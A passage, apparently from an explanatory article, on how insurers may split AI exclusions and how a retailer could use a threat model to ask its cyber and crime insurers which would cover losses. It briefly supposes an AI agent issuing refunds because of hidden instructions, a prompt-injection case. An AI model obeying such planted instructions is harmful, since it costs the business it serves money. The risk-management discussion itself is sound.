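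Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks filings, expect insurers to split AI exclusions into blanket ones and ones that restore cover for AI use the customer has disclosed and can audit, according to Big “I”. Under the second kind, a retailer could regain cover only by finding its agents and recording what they do. That would give it a reason to review them, which Berkley's exclusion does not.

In the meantime, Wilson suggests that brokers ask how an insurer expects its wording to apply to plausible claims. A threat model can supply these claims. For example, before the launch, the retailer could take the row on hidden instructions from its STRIDE table and ask its cyber and crime insurers in writing which of them, if either, would pay for the refunds.
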